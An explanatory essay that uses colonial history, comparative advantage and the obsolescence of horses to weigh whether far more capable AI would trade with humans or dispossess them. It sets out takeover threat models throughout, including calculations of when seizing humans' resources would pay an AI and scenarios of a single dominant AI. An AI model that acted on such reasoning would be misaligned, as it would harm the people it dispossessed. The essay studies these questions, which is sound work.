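# What colonial trade and conquest suggest about relations between humans and stronger AI

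## Why people compare advanced AI to colonial powers

Nobody has yet lived beside machines more capable than humans at everything, so people who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often turn to the history of colonialism as the nearest precedent. Many choose the centuries after 1492, when European states reached peoples whom they could often overpower. Some of those meetings led to long commerce, others to conquest and the loss of nearly all the weaker people's land, and both optimists and pessimists about AI cite this record. The term "AI colonialism" can also refer to what the AI industry does to people today. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022) reports on scholars who see colonial patterns in that conduct. In the comparison discussed here, the stronger party is the AI systems themselves.

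An exchange on the internet forum LessWrong in November 2025 is typical. One writer disputed the idea that humans will be safe beside very capable AI because the two can always gain by trading. The writer argued that this reasoning would prove far too much, since the strong often don't bother to trade with the weak. The writer's examples were that people do not trade with ants and that Europeans "didn't trade much" with Native Americans. A commenter called the second example wildly mistaken and said that trade between colonists and Native Americans was intensive and widespread. They traded furs, deerskins, and shell beads that were once legal money in Massachusetts, the commenter said, and colonists bought large tracts of land. The writer answered that the word "much" was deliberate, and that the trade was very minor compared with the theft.

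Historical sources support the commenter's examples. Christina Snyder's book *Slavery in Indian Country*, quoted in Daily Kos' *Indians 101 The eighteenth century fur and hide trade* (2021), says that merchants in Charles Town, South Carolina, were supplied with 54,000 deerskins a year between 1700 and 1715, and more than 150,000 a year by the middle of the century. Few Europeans hunted for themselves. Macmillan's textbook chapter *The World Hunt* says they waited at coastal settlements, and later at inland forts, for Native hunters to bring the skins, then haggled over the price and paid in guns, blankets, metal tools and drink. The chapter describes the hunters as cheap labor, though not directly coerced. The beads were called wampum, and a history of colonial money from the University of Notre Dame records that the Massachusetts General Court fixed their value at six to a penny in November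 1637.

But also in 1637, English soldiers and their Native allies burned the Pequot village at Mystic, in what is now Connecticut. The land sales support both sides of the dispute. Malpica (2021), in *Uncommon Ground*, a thesis on the Pawtucket-Pennacook people of Massachusetts, finds that they had their own political and economic reasons to trade, share land and ally with the English, and that this middle ground was brief. So heavy trade and heavy theft went on in the same places, sometimes in the same year. Figures on the deerskin trade cannot settle the dispute, because the two people on LessWrong were not quite arguing about the same thing.

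### Three questions inside one comparison

The comparison mixes three questions. Could the stronger party win a fight? Would it gain more by fighting than by making deals? And what happens to the weaker party in the end, whether or not there is a fight?

People mostly cite the conquistadors, the Spanish adventurers who brought down the Aztec and Inca empires, when discussing whether AI could win a conflict with humans. Their victories against long odds show that a small force with some advantages can win, but not that fighting served it better than the alternatives would have. Many strong states have left alone weak neighbours they could have beaten.

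The optimists focus on whether fighting is worthwhile. Guive Assadi argues from colonial history that stronger powers usually gained more from trade than from seizure. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs some basic legal rights, such as the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Humans and AIs could then make many small deals over time, and the value of future deals would make peace the better strategy for both. This argument about incentives leaves open what happens to a party whose deals stop being worth much.

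A weaker party can lose power or its livelihood without a war, so a history that records only wars would miss some of these losses. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and favours developing it faster, distinguishes violent disempowerment, in which AIs take power by force, from a peaceful kind, in which humans hand power over through law and commerce. He thinks the peaceful kind would probably be morally good, or at least neutral. Another forum user asked him about a case in which AIs lawfully buy up farmland for other uses and, over months or years, large numbers of people become unable to provide for themselves. Barnett agreed that this would be bad. He does not expect it, because he thinks automation will create enough wealth for people to live on dividends, welfare, family support, charity and the few jobs where customers prefer a human. The disagreement is about how much wealth there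 will be and who will share in it.

Expropriation means taking property without the owner's consent or fair payment, and total expropriation leaves the owner nothing. Much of colonial history falls between a fair sale and total expropriation, including taxes, forced labour, treaties signed under threat, and purchases in which buyer and seller understood "sale" differently. This is one reason both camps find examples so easily.

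The newcomers' goals also matter. In a settler colony, such as Massachusetts, they want the land itself, to live on and farm. In a trading-post colony, they hold ports or forts for commerce and leave most of the land to its inhabitants, as the Portuguese did for centuries along much of the African coast. Fur traders need living hunters who know the country, while farmers need the inhabitants' fields. Both kinds of colonization could happen in one region. In South Carolina, traders bought deerskins from the interior while planters spread out from the coast.

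### What "advanced AI" means in the comparison

The pessimists fear misaligned AI, meaning an AI whose goals conflict with those of the people who made it or live with it. An AI that wanted people to do well would have little reason to weigh trading with them against seizing what they have. The pessimists usually also have in mind a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly everything.

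No such system exists in late 2026. The best current AI systems finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, prove mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and do a growing share of the research behind their successors. They run on chips that people make, in buildings that people build and power, and companies decide which models to run and for what purpose. For now, people and AI systems depend on each other. The colonial comparison is about a later time, when AI might depend on people much less.

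How soon that time comes, and how much warning people get, depends partly on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Many Native nations had generations to learn what Europeans wanted and to acquire their weapons. People might have less time. *The future will be weirder than that* describes a hypothetical future in which trillions of superhuman AIs think at a hundred times human speed. It illustrates this by compressing English history from 1520 to 2020 into five years of one person's life. Jamestown, the first lasting English settlement in America, appears around November of the first year. The essay is about how fast AIs would think once they exist, not takeoff speed, but both affect how long the weaker side has to react.

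### Comparative advantage and what it leaves out

The LessWrong post was a reply to Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who had built an online tool to illustrate comparative advantage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* describes the tool as showing that even if AIs were substantially better than people at everything, total output would be highest with people still doing some of the work. Krier acknowledged at the time that this is not enough to ensure that humans flourish.

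In 1817, David Ricardo set out the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can both gain from exchange even if one is better at producing everything. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* illustrates it with a master craftsman and an apprentice. The master is better at every task, including winding bobbins, but the apprentice should wind them because an hour of the master's time is worth more elsewhere. The term refers to who does a thing better relative to the other things they could be doing, but the economist Noah Smith warns on his blog Noahpinion that people take it to mean who does the thing better.

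In *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives an example in which a human and an AI can each make hamburgers and cat videos, and energy is the only resource they use.

| | Energy for one hamburger | Energy for one video | Hamburgers given up per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules | 1 |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules | 4 |

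The AI is far better at making both hamburgers and videos. But a video takes the human as much energy as one hamburger and takes the AI as much as four, so trading at any rate between one and four hamburgers per video leaves both better off. Armstrong sets the rate at two. The human uses 10,000 joules to make a video and trades it for two hamburgers that would have taken 20,000 joules to make. The AI uses 10 joules to make two hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20.

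The AI saves only 10 joules by trading, while the human uses 10,000 joules to make the video, enough for the AI to make 500. If the AI can take the human's energy supply, it gains a thousand times what it gains by trading. Armstrong concludes that the AI would much rather dispossess the human, and that only well-designed motives or the expectation of losing more than it gained would stop it.

Armstrong adds that if the human could make a hundred videos a day and the world lasted a single day, the AI would try to seize everything even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. That figure seems too low. The AI could make 50,000 videos with the energy the human uses to make a hundred, so at those odds the attempt yields one video on average, and the calculation omits the trade that a failed attempt would spoil. Trading all day saves the AI 1,000 joules, while seizure would gain it a million. On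 Armstrong's figures, the break-even chance is therefore about one in a thousand, if the AI would lose only its trade by failing. That chance is still frighteningly low, but it rests on a large assumption, because the example contains no army, police, rival AI or damage to the thing seized. A realistic estimate would need to include what the AI would lose in a fight, which comparative advantage does not measure.

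Ricardo's result compares trading only with being left alone, so it leaves out conquest. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that his own example starts without trade, with England needing 220 hours of work to supply itself with a unit each of cloth and wine. The result also doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, makes this point with horses in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He argues that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues to exist, but a horse's work is not always worth the cost of its hay, and owners have sent horses to the glue factory.

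Armstrong argues that rich countries do not routinely seize poor ones because real cases seldom match his calculation. Hardly any nation is better than another at everything, let alone by the margins in his calculation. Most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader has to win over and rebuild. Governments also fear losses, rarely plan for the very long run, and have to persuade their own elites and public. These are all facts about human societies that may or may not carry over to AI, and colonial history is useful largely because several of them varied in it.

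### Why people do not trade with ants

The ants in the LessWrong post come from an older saying in the same debate, that a superintelligence would no more trade with people than people trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, agrees that people don't trade with ants but disputes the usual explanation, which is that ants have nothing worth buying, or nothing that people couldn't just take. Grace lists work that ants could do and that nobody can take from them by force, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, finding leaks in walls, or chasing other insects off crops. She estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, or roughly $3 worth of sugar, so $5 might hire the colony. She guesses that for this price it could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean.

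She argues that the deal fails because people cannot tell ants what they want or what they would give in return, and ants may lack the memory to keep a promise. Both sides would gain if people could convey even a very crude message, such as that leaving the house now means a plate of honey in the garden. Barnett made a similar point in the 2025 thread about mosquitoes, which would benefit from a contract that supplied them with stored blood in return for never biting anyone.

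AI can talk to people, so language is not a barrier between them, just as it largely stopped being one between Europeans and Native Americans once interpreters had learned both languages. Grace does not think this settles the matter in humanity's favour, because ants can do many things that people cannot, while people may at some point have no such skills to offer an AI. The LessWrong writer also objected that an ant with language still could not understand an order to spy on a shipyard, and that people might be just as incapable of doing what a superintelligence wanted. That may be right about the most difficult work, but the objection is weaker against the simplest bargains, in which one side pays the other to get out of the way. Such a bargain can still be very bad for the side that has to move.

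### How much a few famous cases can show

Even people who agree on all the definitions tend to argue from a handful of stories, which is poor evidence. Writers choose these stories for drama, so they prefer the fall of an empire to a few hundred men over a fort where company clerks bought pepper for eighty years. Pessimists' examples lean towards catastrophe, while optimists' lean towards unusually durable partnerships. A fairer test would gather all the meetings of strong and weak societies that historians know of, including the dull ones, and look for what the good outcomes had in common and what the bad ones did.

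The cases are also not independent. Pizarro went to Peru knowing what Cortés had done in Mexico, and the same few empires, diseases and Atlantic markets were involved in many of the cases. Fifty dispossessed nations in North America are therefore closer to a few trials with many victims than to fifty separate trials. Using them to calculate a percentage chance that AI will dispossess humans would count the same causes many times.

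Everyone involved in colonial trade and conquest was human. Colonizer and colonized ate similar food, lived about as long, thought at the same speed and could learn each other's trades. The gap between them lay in weapons, numbers, organisation and resistance to disease, never in intelligence, so the colonial record contains no example of humans dealing with something more intelligent than themselves.

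That last point can be pushed too far. If "AI is different" is enough to dismiss any precedent, we are left with intuitions about minds that do not exist yet, which are hardly more reliable. The objection is stronger if critics specify the difference and explain whether it makes AI more or less likely to act as colonial powers did. For example, an AI does not eat, so it would lack the settlers' oldest motive for taking a cornfield, though it might still want the land for solar panels.

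## The case that stronger powers gain more from trade than from seizure

The optimists could be right even about an unkind AI that could win a war, as long as fighting would leave it worse off than making a deal. A rational agent would then choose the deal. Barnett uses mosquitoes to illustrate this. Killing every mosquito would be a huge undertaking and would harm the environment, while stored blood from cattle or pigs would be fairly cheap and would suit most species. If mosquitoes could keep a bargain, he argues, people who cared nothing for their welfare would still do better to supply them with blood than to exterminate them.

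People often object that technology will one day make eradication easy. Barnett replies that the same progress should also make stored blood cheaper, so anyone who expects eradication has to explain why its cost would fall faster. He was arguing only against the belief that the very powerful always wipe out the weak instead of trading with them, and he said that applying the argument to AI would take much more explanation.

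Whether peace is cheaper than eradication depends partly on the interest rate, because the stronger side pays for eradication once but for peace every year. Suppose eradication costs 100 and the blood costs 4 a year. If savings earn 5%, a fund of 80 will pay for the blood forever, so peace is cheaper. If they earn 3%, the fund has to be 133, and eradication is cheaper. Halving both costs changes neither answer, as Barnett would expect. But eradication becomes more attractive the less an agent discounts the future, and an AI might be far more patient than a government. The example also leaves out what the stronger side could do with the weaker side's land and energy, which better technology might make more valuable.

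Economists have a more general version of this argument, which a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum used to answer the philosopher Dung. In *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues that misaligned AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, partly because taking control helps with a large range of goals. The critic replied that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that large countries constantly try to conquer the world, since their goals also differ from their neighbours'. The critic added that simple economic models of war do not predict that war is normal, even though they assume the parties care nothing for each other. War is risky and destroys some of what the parties are fighting over, so both can usually do better by negotiating, and the critic thinks this holds even when one is much more powerful.

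Another participant replied that economists are still confused about why wars happen, and described a simple way one could start. Suppose the AIs think they have a 99% chance of winning and the humans think they have a 50% chance. Each side will refuse a settlement worse than it expects from fighting. Together they expect 149% of the prize, so no division satisfies both unless their combined losses from war would equal about half the prize. Dung answered that a unified human agent with enough power and no concern for others would probably try to take control too. He found the outcome hard to predict if the agent was not unified or had some concern for others.

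Peace can also come on poor terms. A party with a 1% chance of winning has little to bargain with, so it is likely to get a bad settlement. The critic was content with a future in which humans receive less than 1% of the world's income, provided they live well and AIs treat them well, but many pessimists would call that a defeat.

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, calls the probability of human extinction directly caused by AI "very low", without giving a percentage. He would accept a one-year delay in AI development to cut that probability by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to cut it by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress might have saved would die in that decade.

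### Why AIs might leave idle humans their property

Trade protects people only while they have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein's proposal for AI rights assumes that AIs will want to hire humans, for example to maintain data centres. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, drops that assumption. He thinks AIs could leave people their property even if human labour were worthless and everyone lived on rent, dividends and interest. (Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs and that Barnett co-founded, so the two optimists are not entirely independent witnesses.)

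In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, Assadi starts his argument with what property is for. If nobody owned houses, he says, he would have to go door to door every day looking for an empty one. A restaurant owner who might lose the place tomorrow has little reason to clean the floors. Property works because people expect each other to respect it, much as drivers keep to one side of the road because other drivers do. Game theorists use the term "focal point" for the outcome that everyone expects everyone else to choose.

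If property is a focal point, its safety doesn't depend on affection or on the owner's ability to fight. Assadi thinks it doesn't depend on instinct either. He points out that hunter-gatherers typically make a skilled hunter share the kill, and may ridicule, shun or even murder one who refuses.

Taking everything from one group makes other owners fear they will be next, so they work and invest less, and the robbers find less to buy with what they took. If AIs earn wages and own land, shares and bonds, many of them will expect newer models to make them obsolete and leave them living on their savings, as the humans would be. An AI that helps strip humans of their property for being useless helps set a rule that may later apply to itself. Assadi thinks this would restrain even an AI that wanted nothing but paperclips, the stock example of an alien goal. It could work, invest and buy paperclips,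 and if there were many other AIs, revolution would be a risky way to get more.

For example, Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't expropriate Alaska, whose non-federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi acknowledges that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the biggest reason they don't seize Alaska's wealth is that total expropriation would destroy trust in property everywhere.

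A weakness of the example is that the prize is small. A trillion dollars is about $3,000 for each American and less than 1% of what American households own, so even a slight loss of confidence in markets would wipe out the gain. But humans start out owning nearly everything. If AIs became strong enough to seize it early on, they would gain most of the world's wealth and risk little property of their own. The comparison with Alaska fits better later, once AIs own most things, as Assadi expects, and human holdings are a small share.

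### War Communism and the fear of being next

Assadi's main historical evidence for the damage is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' economic policy from 1918 to 1921. They nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants, suppressed private trade and took steps towards abolishing money. Trotsky later recalled that Lenin predicted socialism would rule within half a year. Assadi told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people.

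Economic historians give similar figures when they compare 1920 or 1921 with the years before the collapse. But the same period included much of a world war, two revolutions, a civil war, a blockade and the loss of industrial regions such as Poland, so expropriation can explain only part of the fall. Output recovered during the 1920s, after Lenin allowed private trade again and replaced grain seizures with a tax. The recovery supports Assadi, although most of the fighting had also stopped by then.

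A bigger problem is that the Bolsheviks attacked property in general. Assadi needs cases in which rulers took everything from one group and everyone else lost confidence, but sometimes other owners stayed confident. Henry VIII's government closed England's monasteries between 1536 and 1540 and took their land, which was a large share of the country. It sold much of this land to gentlemen and merchants, who then had good reason to prevent the seizure from being reversed. Most of the monks received pensions, which fits Assadi's claim that total expropriation is rare. But the English economy did not collapse, because other landowners could see that they were unlikely to be next. Settlers in America likewise held secure titles to land that Native nations had lost.

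Assadi considers this possibility under the heading of property rights for AIs only. He replies that people can divide the world into groups in countless ways, most of which never lead to war, let alone extermination. He also thinks that denying AIs rights would make "AIs against humans" a more natural division. He notes that slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate killing, as in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the deaths of the French who remained in Haiti. This is a fair argument for not giving AIs a common grievance, but it doesn't show that AIs without one would fail to notice which owners were human.

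### What conquerors left to the conquered

Assadi thinks people exaggerate how much conquerors took. He said on the podcast AXRP that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles because this made Mexico easier to run. He is largely right about the family. Cortés granted the tribute from the town of Tacuba to the emperor Moctezuma's daughter Isabel, and one of Moctezuma's great-grandsons became a Spanish count in 1627. Descendants drew pensions from the Mexican treasury until the 1930s. Many local lords also kept land and titles, and collected tribute for the Spanish.

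But it is overstated as a picture of the conquest. The Spanish tortured Cuauhtémoc, the last Aztec emperor, to find out where his gold was, and hanged him in 1525. Commoners owed tribute and often labour to their new masters. The nobles' position weakened over the century as epidemics killed the people who worked for them and Spaniards acquired more of the land. Assadi adds that the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its lands, but Spain was rewarding it for fighting beside Cortés against the Aztecs.

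Assadi's Indian example holds up better. More than 500 princely states, covering about two-fifths of the subcontinent, survived until British rule ended in 1947. The Indian army ended the independence of Hyderabad's ruler in 1948 but left him with a huge private fortune. Assadi says the rulers of Hyderabad kept their property until that year and then lost it, so the case is a little stronger than he makes it.

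Hyderabad survived, but it had to pay for troops under British command, and in 1853 it gave up control of Berar, a rich cotton-growing province, to cover the bill. The East India Company annexed other states outright in the 1840s and 1850s, including Satara and Jhansi, whose rulers had died without a natural heir. These annexations helped provoke the rebellion of 1857, and the next year Queen Victoria promised to respect the remaining princes' rights and seek no more territory. Britain learned this restraint partly from the rebellion. The optimists can fairly cite it as evidence that seizure harms the stronger power, but several dynasties had already lost their states by then.

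In his most vivid story, Assadi says that after conquering China the Mongols planned to kill the inhabitants and turn the country into pasture, until a Mongol nobleman, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax it instead. Chucai was actually a Khitan, not a Mongol. His people had once ruled part of northern China, and he had served the Jin dynasty, which the Mongols were overthrowing. Assadi also attributes the story to *The Secret History of the Mongols*, a thirteenth-century chronicle, but it comes from Chucai's biography in the official history of the Yuan, the Mongols' dynasty in China.

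In the biography, some courtiers tell the Great Khan Ögedei that the Chinese are of no use to the state and propose clearing them off the land to make pasture. Chucai replies that taxes on land, trade, salt, alcohol and iron could raise 500,000 ounces of silver a year, along with silk and grain. Ögedei lets him try and is delighted when the revenue arrives in 1231.

Chucai did set up a tax system. The extermination plan is more doubtful, because his biographer wanted to honour him and had every reason to make the alternative sound monstrous. The biography also describes only a proposal by a few courtiers, not a settled policy. The taxes came after two decades of war. The number of registered households in northern China had fallen by roughly three-quarters since the early 1200s, although flight and poor records account for part of the drop. Around 1240 Ögedei let a merchant collect the taxes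 at double the previous quota, over Chucai's objections.

Assadi is right that these conquerors did not take everything, but their restraint is much weaker evidence for his explanation. Spain, Britain and the Mongols had little reason to worry that robbing a prince would endanger their own property. They needed peasants to produce the revenue and local elites to help collect it, and that motive for restraint would disappear in an economy where humans did nothing useful. Assadi accepts nineteenth-century Tasmania as the most plausible case of total expropriation that served the stronger side's interests.

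### Idle humans and partial seizures

On AXRP, Filan suggested that if humans produce nothing, AIs could adopt an obvious rule of excluding only those who do no useful work, and AIs who still contribute would have nothing to fear. Assadi answered that an AI that is useful now will one day be obsolete but will still own what it has saved, so the same rule would eventually threaten it too.

Filan wondered what would happen if progress eventually produced AIs that nothing could replace. Assadi thought that fashions and social needs might keep changing even then, but his better answer was that robbing humans could provoke other AIs. If the best AIs did 60% of the work, lesser AIs did 40% and humans did none, the lesser AIs might respond to a robbery of humans by striking or demanding higher wages, and the best AIs could lose more than they stole. Filan pointed out that the best AIs could seize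 the lesser ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi replied that AIs under threat could wreck their computers first, and that small, cheap models would probably remain the right choice for simple jobs, so someone would have to rebuild them.

Filan's best counterexample was the way people treat pigs. By Assadi's logic, people who expect AIs to surpass them should spare weaker creatures to avoid setting a bad precedent. Filan's impression was that vegetarians are more common among people who work on AI risk than in the general population, but are still a minority. Assadi replied that animals don't follow any rule against killing, so people have no bargain with them to break. He added that most people have never thought about stronger successors, while AIs won't be able to avoid thinking about them, and that perhaps he should become vegetarian again. The point about bargains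 is good, because humans, unlike pigs, can keep agreements. The second reply is weaker, because people who work on AI risk have thought about stronger successors, and most of them still eat meat.

Filan also suspected that AIs might do business in ways humans could not follow, and leave humans out. Assadi compared Amazon with a man selling ice cream on the beach. Amazon does not take the man's stock, even though he could not explain its corporate structure or software. But he lives under a government that is stronger than Amazon and would punish the theft. The comparison is reassuring only if something would similarly punish AIs that stole from humans.

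Filan and Assadi largely agreed about partial seizure. Filan observed that countries seldom take everything from each other but often take something, and that this must sometimes benefit the taker. Assadi accepted that. He thinks Thomas Jefferson's policy, which he describes as pressing Native nations to part with most of their land in return for farm tools and training, was economically rational, though he doesn't call it just. He considers Andrew Jackson's later removal of the Cherokee both irrational and wrong. His argument is therefore mainly about total expropriation, and it could be correct even if humans lose half of what they own. He told Filan that if people deny AIs all rights, a war might eventually leave humans with less than they were due, "but we still get something."

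Filan also worried that a single theft might start a chain reaction. He imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of attempting expropriation, and that one attempt would give the others less reason to hold back. If a hundred AIs chose independently, the chance that at least one would try would be about 39%. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and said AIs might police one another to protect the system. They would have good reason to, at least while they believed the system could be saved.

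### When the argument would fail

Assadi accepts that his argument needs many kinds of AI with different levels of ability. A single AI far ahead of everyone else would have no other owners to frighten and no economy it needed to preserve. If it could kill all humans and build its own advanced technology in a few days, he writes, it would have "no instrumental reason not to steal everything." AIs that could coordinate perfectly would be in a similar position. He also assumes that AIs would have no particular hatred of humans.

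Progress must also be gradual, so that AIs spend years working within human law and acquiring property under it before they can do without people. Assadi thinks this is likely because AI abilities are uneven. In January 2026 he noted that AIs could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book flights, and he expected such gaps to keep humans and AIs working together for a long time.

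A software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster, could upset this. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth that looks at how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if that number is above one and fizzles out if it is below one. He thinks there is perhaps an even chance that it has recently been above one. But he expects it to be lower during an explosion, when AIs would have to work with a fixed supply of chips and produce all their own data, and he puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10%.

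Someone would also have to build AIs that can own property. Filan asked why a company would spend a fortune training an AI that could then demand wages. Assadi answered that companies would have to create AIs that wanted to hand over their earnings, which would give the companies a commercial reason to avoid misaligned AI. Alternatively, the law could give a company a share of what its AI earned. Filan objected that if companies could make AIs that generous, property rights would hardly be needed. Assadi agreed that his proposal would be pointless if companies could be sure of doing that forever. But he expects the values of later AIs to drift from those of the first ones, and he wants the property system in place when that happens.

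Assadi told AXRP that if people followed his advice, the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement would be "maybe 5%", which he then raised to 5 to 10%. He thought the risk might be twice as high without property rights for AIs. Much of the risk that would remain even with those rights comes from the possibility that one AI, or a close-knit society of AIs, quickly outgrows the rest of the world economy. He concedes that property rights would not help in that case.

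## The case that trade lasts only while the weaker side is useful or dangerous

Assadi's argument relies on robbers fearing for their own property. Pessimists doubt that this fear would restrain a party that could gain enormously from a theft and had little to fear from the victim. They think strong powers have spared weak peoples either because they wanted something the weak could supply or because attacking was too dangerous, and either reason can disappear.

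In Armstrong's hamburger example, an AI could gain far more by taking a human's energy than by trading for what the human makes with it. The human spends 10,000 joules on one video. The AI could make 2,000 hamburgers with that energy, but it would never trade more than four for the video. Armstrong concludes in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* that an AI will trade with people who already have some protection, but that trade itself adds none. He expects the AI to accept a lower chance of success in taking resources as it becomes more efficient, or as it has more time left to use what it takes.

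Armstrong's example leaves out the option of selling the energy itself. If the human sold it for three hamburgers, that would beat the two he gets for a video, and the AI would use only 15 joules to make them. Stealing the energy would save the AI only those 15 joules, so it would do better to buy unless it would lose less than that by stealing. This weakens the case for expecting a war, but the human still gives up 10,000 joules for three hamburgers. To get 1,000 hamburgers instead, the human would need a rival bidder, a court, or some way to make the AI lose more by stealing than the 5,000 joules it would save. So the pessimists could be right that the AI ends up with the energy, even if nobody fights over it.

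### Land that was worth more than its people's work

Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to America. He writes that Ricardo's law does not guarantee that Europeans would profit from trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because the land may have been worth more than their labour. A critic on LessWrong noted that this is slightly off, because Ricardo's model does imply a gain from peaceful trade. But Europeans might gain more by taking the land.

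South Carolina's deerskin merchants could not easily replace Native hunters, but its rice planters took Native land and could buy enslaved Africans to work it. By about 1708, enslaved Africans outnumbered white colonists. The governor's count that year also included about 1,400 enslaved Native people, so the colony was taking Native people's labour as well as their land.

The same critic imagined an evil twin of Ricardo, in whose model England's dictator conquers Portugal and orders everyone there to make wine or cloth. Comparative advantage would still apply, because the dictator would want each country to do what it does relatively best. But the dictator would decide whether the Portuguese gained anything from it. A conquered people may therefore be kept alive because they are useful and still not be free.

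### Wealth that an invader can use

Rich countries today seldom conquer their neighbours, which the economist Garett Jones has suggested is evidence against AI doom. He argues that if the powerful now prefer trading with the powerless to destroying them, there is little reason to expect something even more powerful to behave differently. Another LessWrong writer answered, much as Armstrong does, that most of a country's value currently lies in its people. The United States could perhaps occupy Mexico, but it would struggle to control its people and would lose a trading partner.

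The writer thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any job a person can, would end this protection. Human labour would be worth no more than the cost of running an AI to do the same work. People would live on income from land, minerals and machines, which are easier to steal than skills. An invader could kill the inhabitants, run copies of its own AIs in their place, and lose hardly any trade. The argument is about countries that have AGI, but it would apply equally to AIs acting for themselves.

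Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 fits this account, because most of Kuwait's wealth was oil, which would have kept flowing whoever ruled. But a coalition drove the Iraqis out within seven months. Labour receives only a little over half of the world's income today, so there is already much other wealth to steal, yet governments rarely try. Alliances, nuclear weapons and the destructiveness of war must explain part of the peace. AGI would remove one reason for restraint, but the account doesn't show that it would remove the others.

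### What happened to the horses

In *The Obsolescence of the Horse*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Lowenstein compares people living under AI to horses. He says that for nearly 6,000 years, human progress increased the demand for horses. They served mainly in war at first, later pulled ploughs, and in the nineteenth century carried goods to and from the railways. People predicted that canals, railways or bicycles would make horses obsolete, but for a long time these predictions were wrong.

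Some of the predictions looked reasonable at the time. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one by 1833, after the railway opened. Yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because trains brought more goods to the stations and horses took them the rest of the way.

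Engines eventually took over nearly all of the horses' remaining jobs. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode 2001) reports that American farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 and fewer than 3 million by 1960. The country used 93 million acres of cropland to feed these animals in 1915 and 5 million in 1960. Farmers planted other crops on the rest and gave most of the horses' pasture to cattle.

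Land is central to Lowenstein's argument because keeping something that is no longer useful means giving up whatever else its food and space could provide. People were fond of horses, he says, but not fond enough to set aside huge areas for their feed forever. An AI with goals of its own would have a similar incentive to use the resources people live on, even if it felt no hostility towards them.

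Comparative advantage did not save horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains this using the example of a farmer who has three acres to plough each day and can earn money by using any spare capacity for haulage.

| | Acres ploughed in a day | Or ton-miles hauled in a day | Ton-miles given up per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Tractor | 5 | 50 | 10 |

The horse gives up less haulage than the tractor for each acre it ploughs, so it should plough. If it ploughs one of the three acres, the tractor can haul an extra 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than it costs to keep the horse, the farmer is better off without it.

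Horses also became cheaper, which delayed the switch to tractors. Olmstead and Rhode find that the inflation-adjusted price of a mature horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Feed prices also fell, partly because tractors had left fewer animals to feed. Farmers in the South could buy horses that northern farms and cities no longer wanted, so they had less reason to buy tractors. Human workers might likewise keep their jobs for a while by accepting lower pay, though that pay might be too little to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that about a billion people in Africa already cannot afford a healthy diet.

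Lowenstein also argues that competition among several superintelligences would not save people. The history of farming gives this some support. There were 186 American tractor manufacturers in 1921, and in January 1922 Henry Ford cut the price of his tractor from $625 to $395. Farmers competed too, and those who kept feeding idle horses had higher costs than neighbours who did not. None of these rivals gained by protecting horses from the others. But Assadi hopes that lesser AIs would gain by protecting human property, because they would expect to be robbed next.

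The horses' end was mostly less violent than Yudkowsky's remark about glue factories suggests. Olmstead and Rhode cite a government study of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, which found that federally inspected slaughterhouses had killed only 6% of them. The share rose later but never reached half. The population fell mainly because breeders produced fewer foals. By 1931 they were raising only about half as many as were needed to maintain it. Many farmers also kept their old animals even after buying a tractor.

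A human population that shrank because fewer children were born would suffer less than one that was massacred, but most people would still call it a disaster. Human numbers might not fall the way horse numbers did, though, because owners decided whether horses bred, and people decide for themselves, at least as long as they can afford children.

### Why pessimists expect both protections to fail

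Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) considers the book the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. On the book's website, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* responds to readers who take comfort from the horses that survived. It notes that the number of horses fell by more than 80% and argues that a similar fall in the human population would be the worst thing that has ever happened. The remaining horses were kept because they were still useful or their owners loved them. If people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper, more fun to ride and more affectionate, even fewer real ones would be left.

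By the same reasoning, people would survive only if they remained useful to a superintelligence or if it cared about them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect neither. They think it would find better uses for the matter and energy that people need, and that developers racing to build it would be unlikely to make it care. (One commenter on the horse-employment essay joked that the Amish, who still farm with horses, are an aligned superintelligence from the horse's point of view.)

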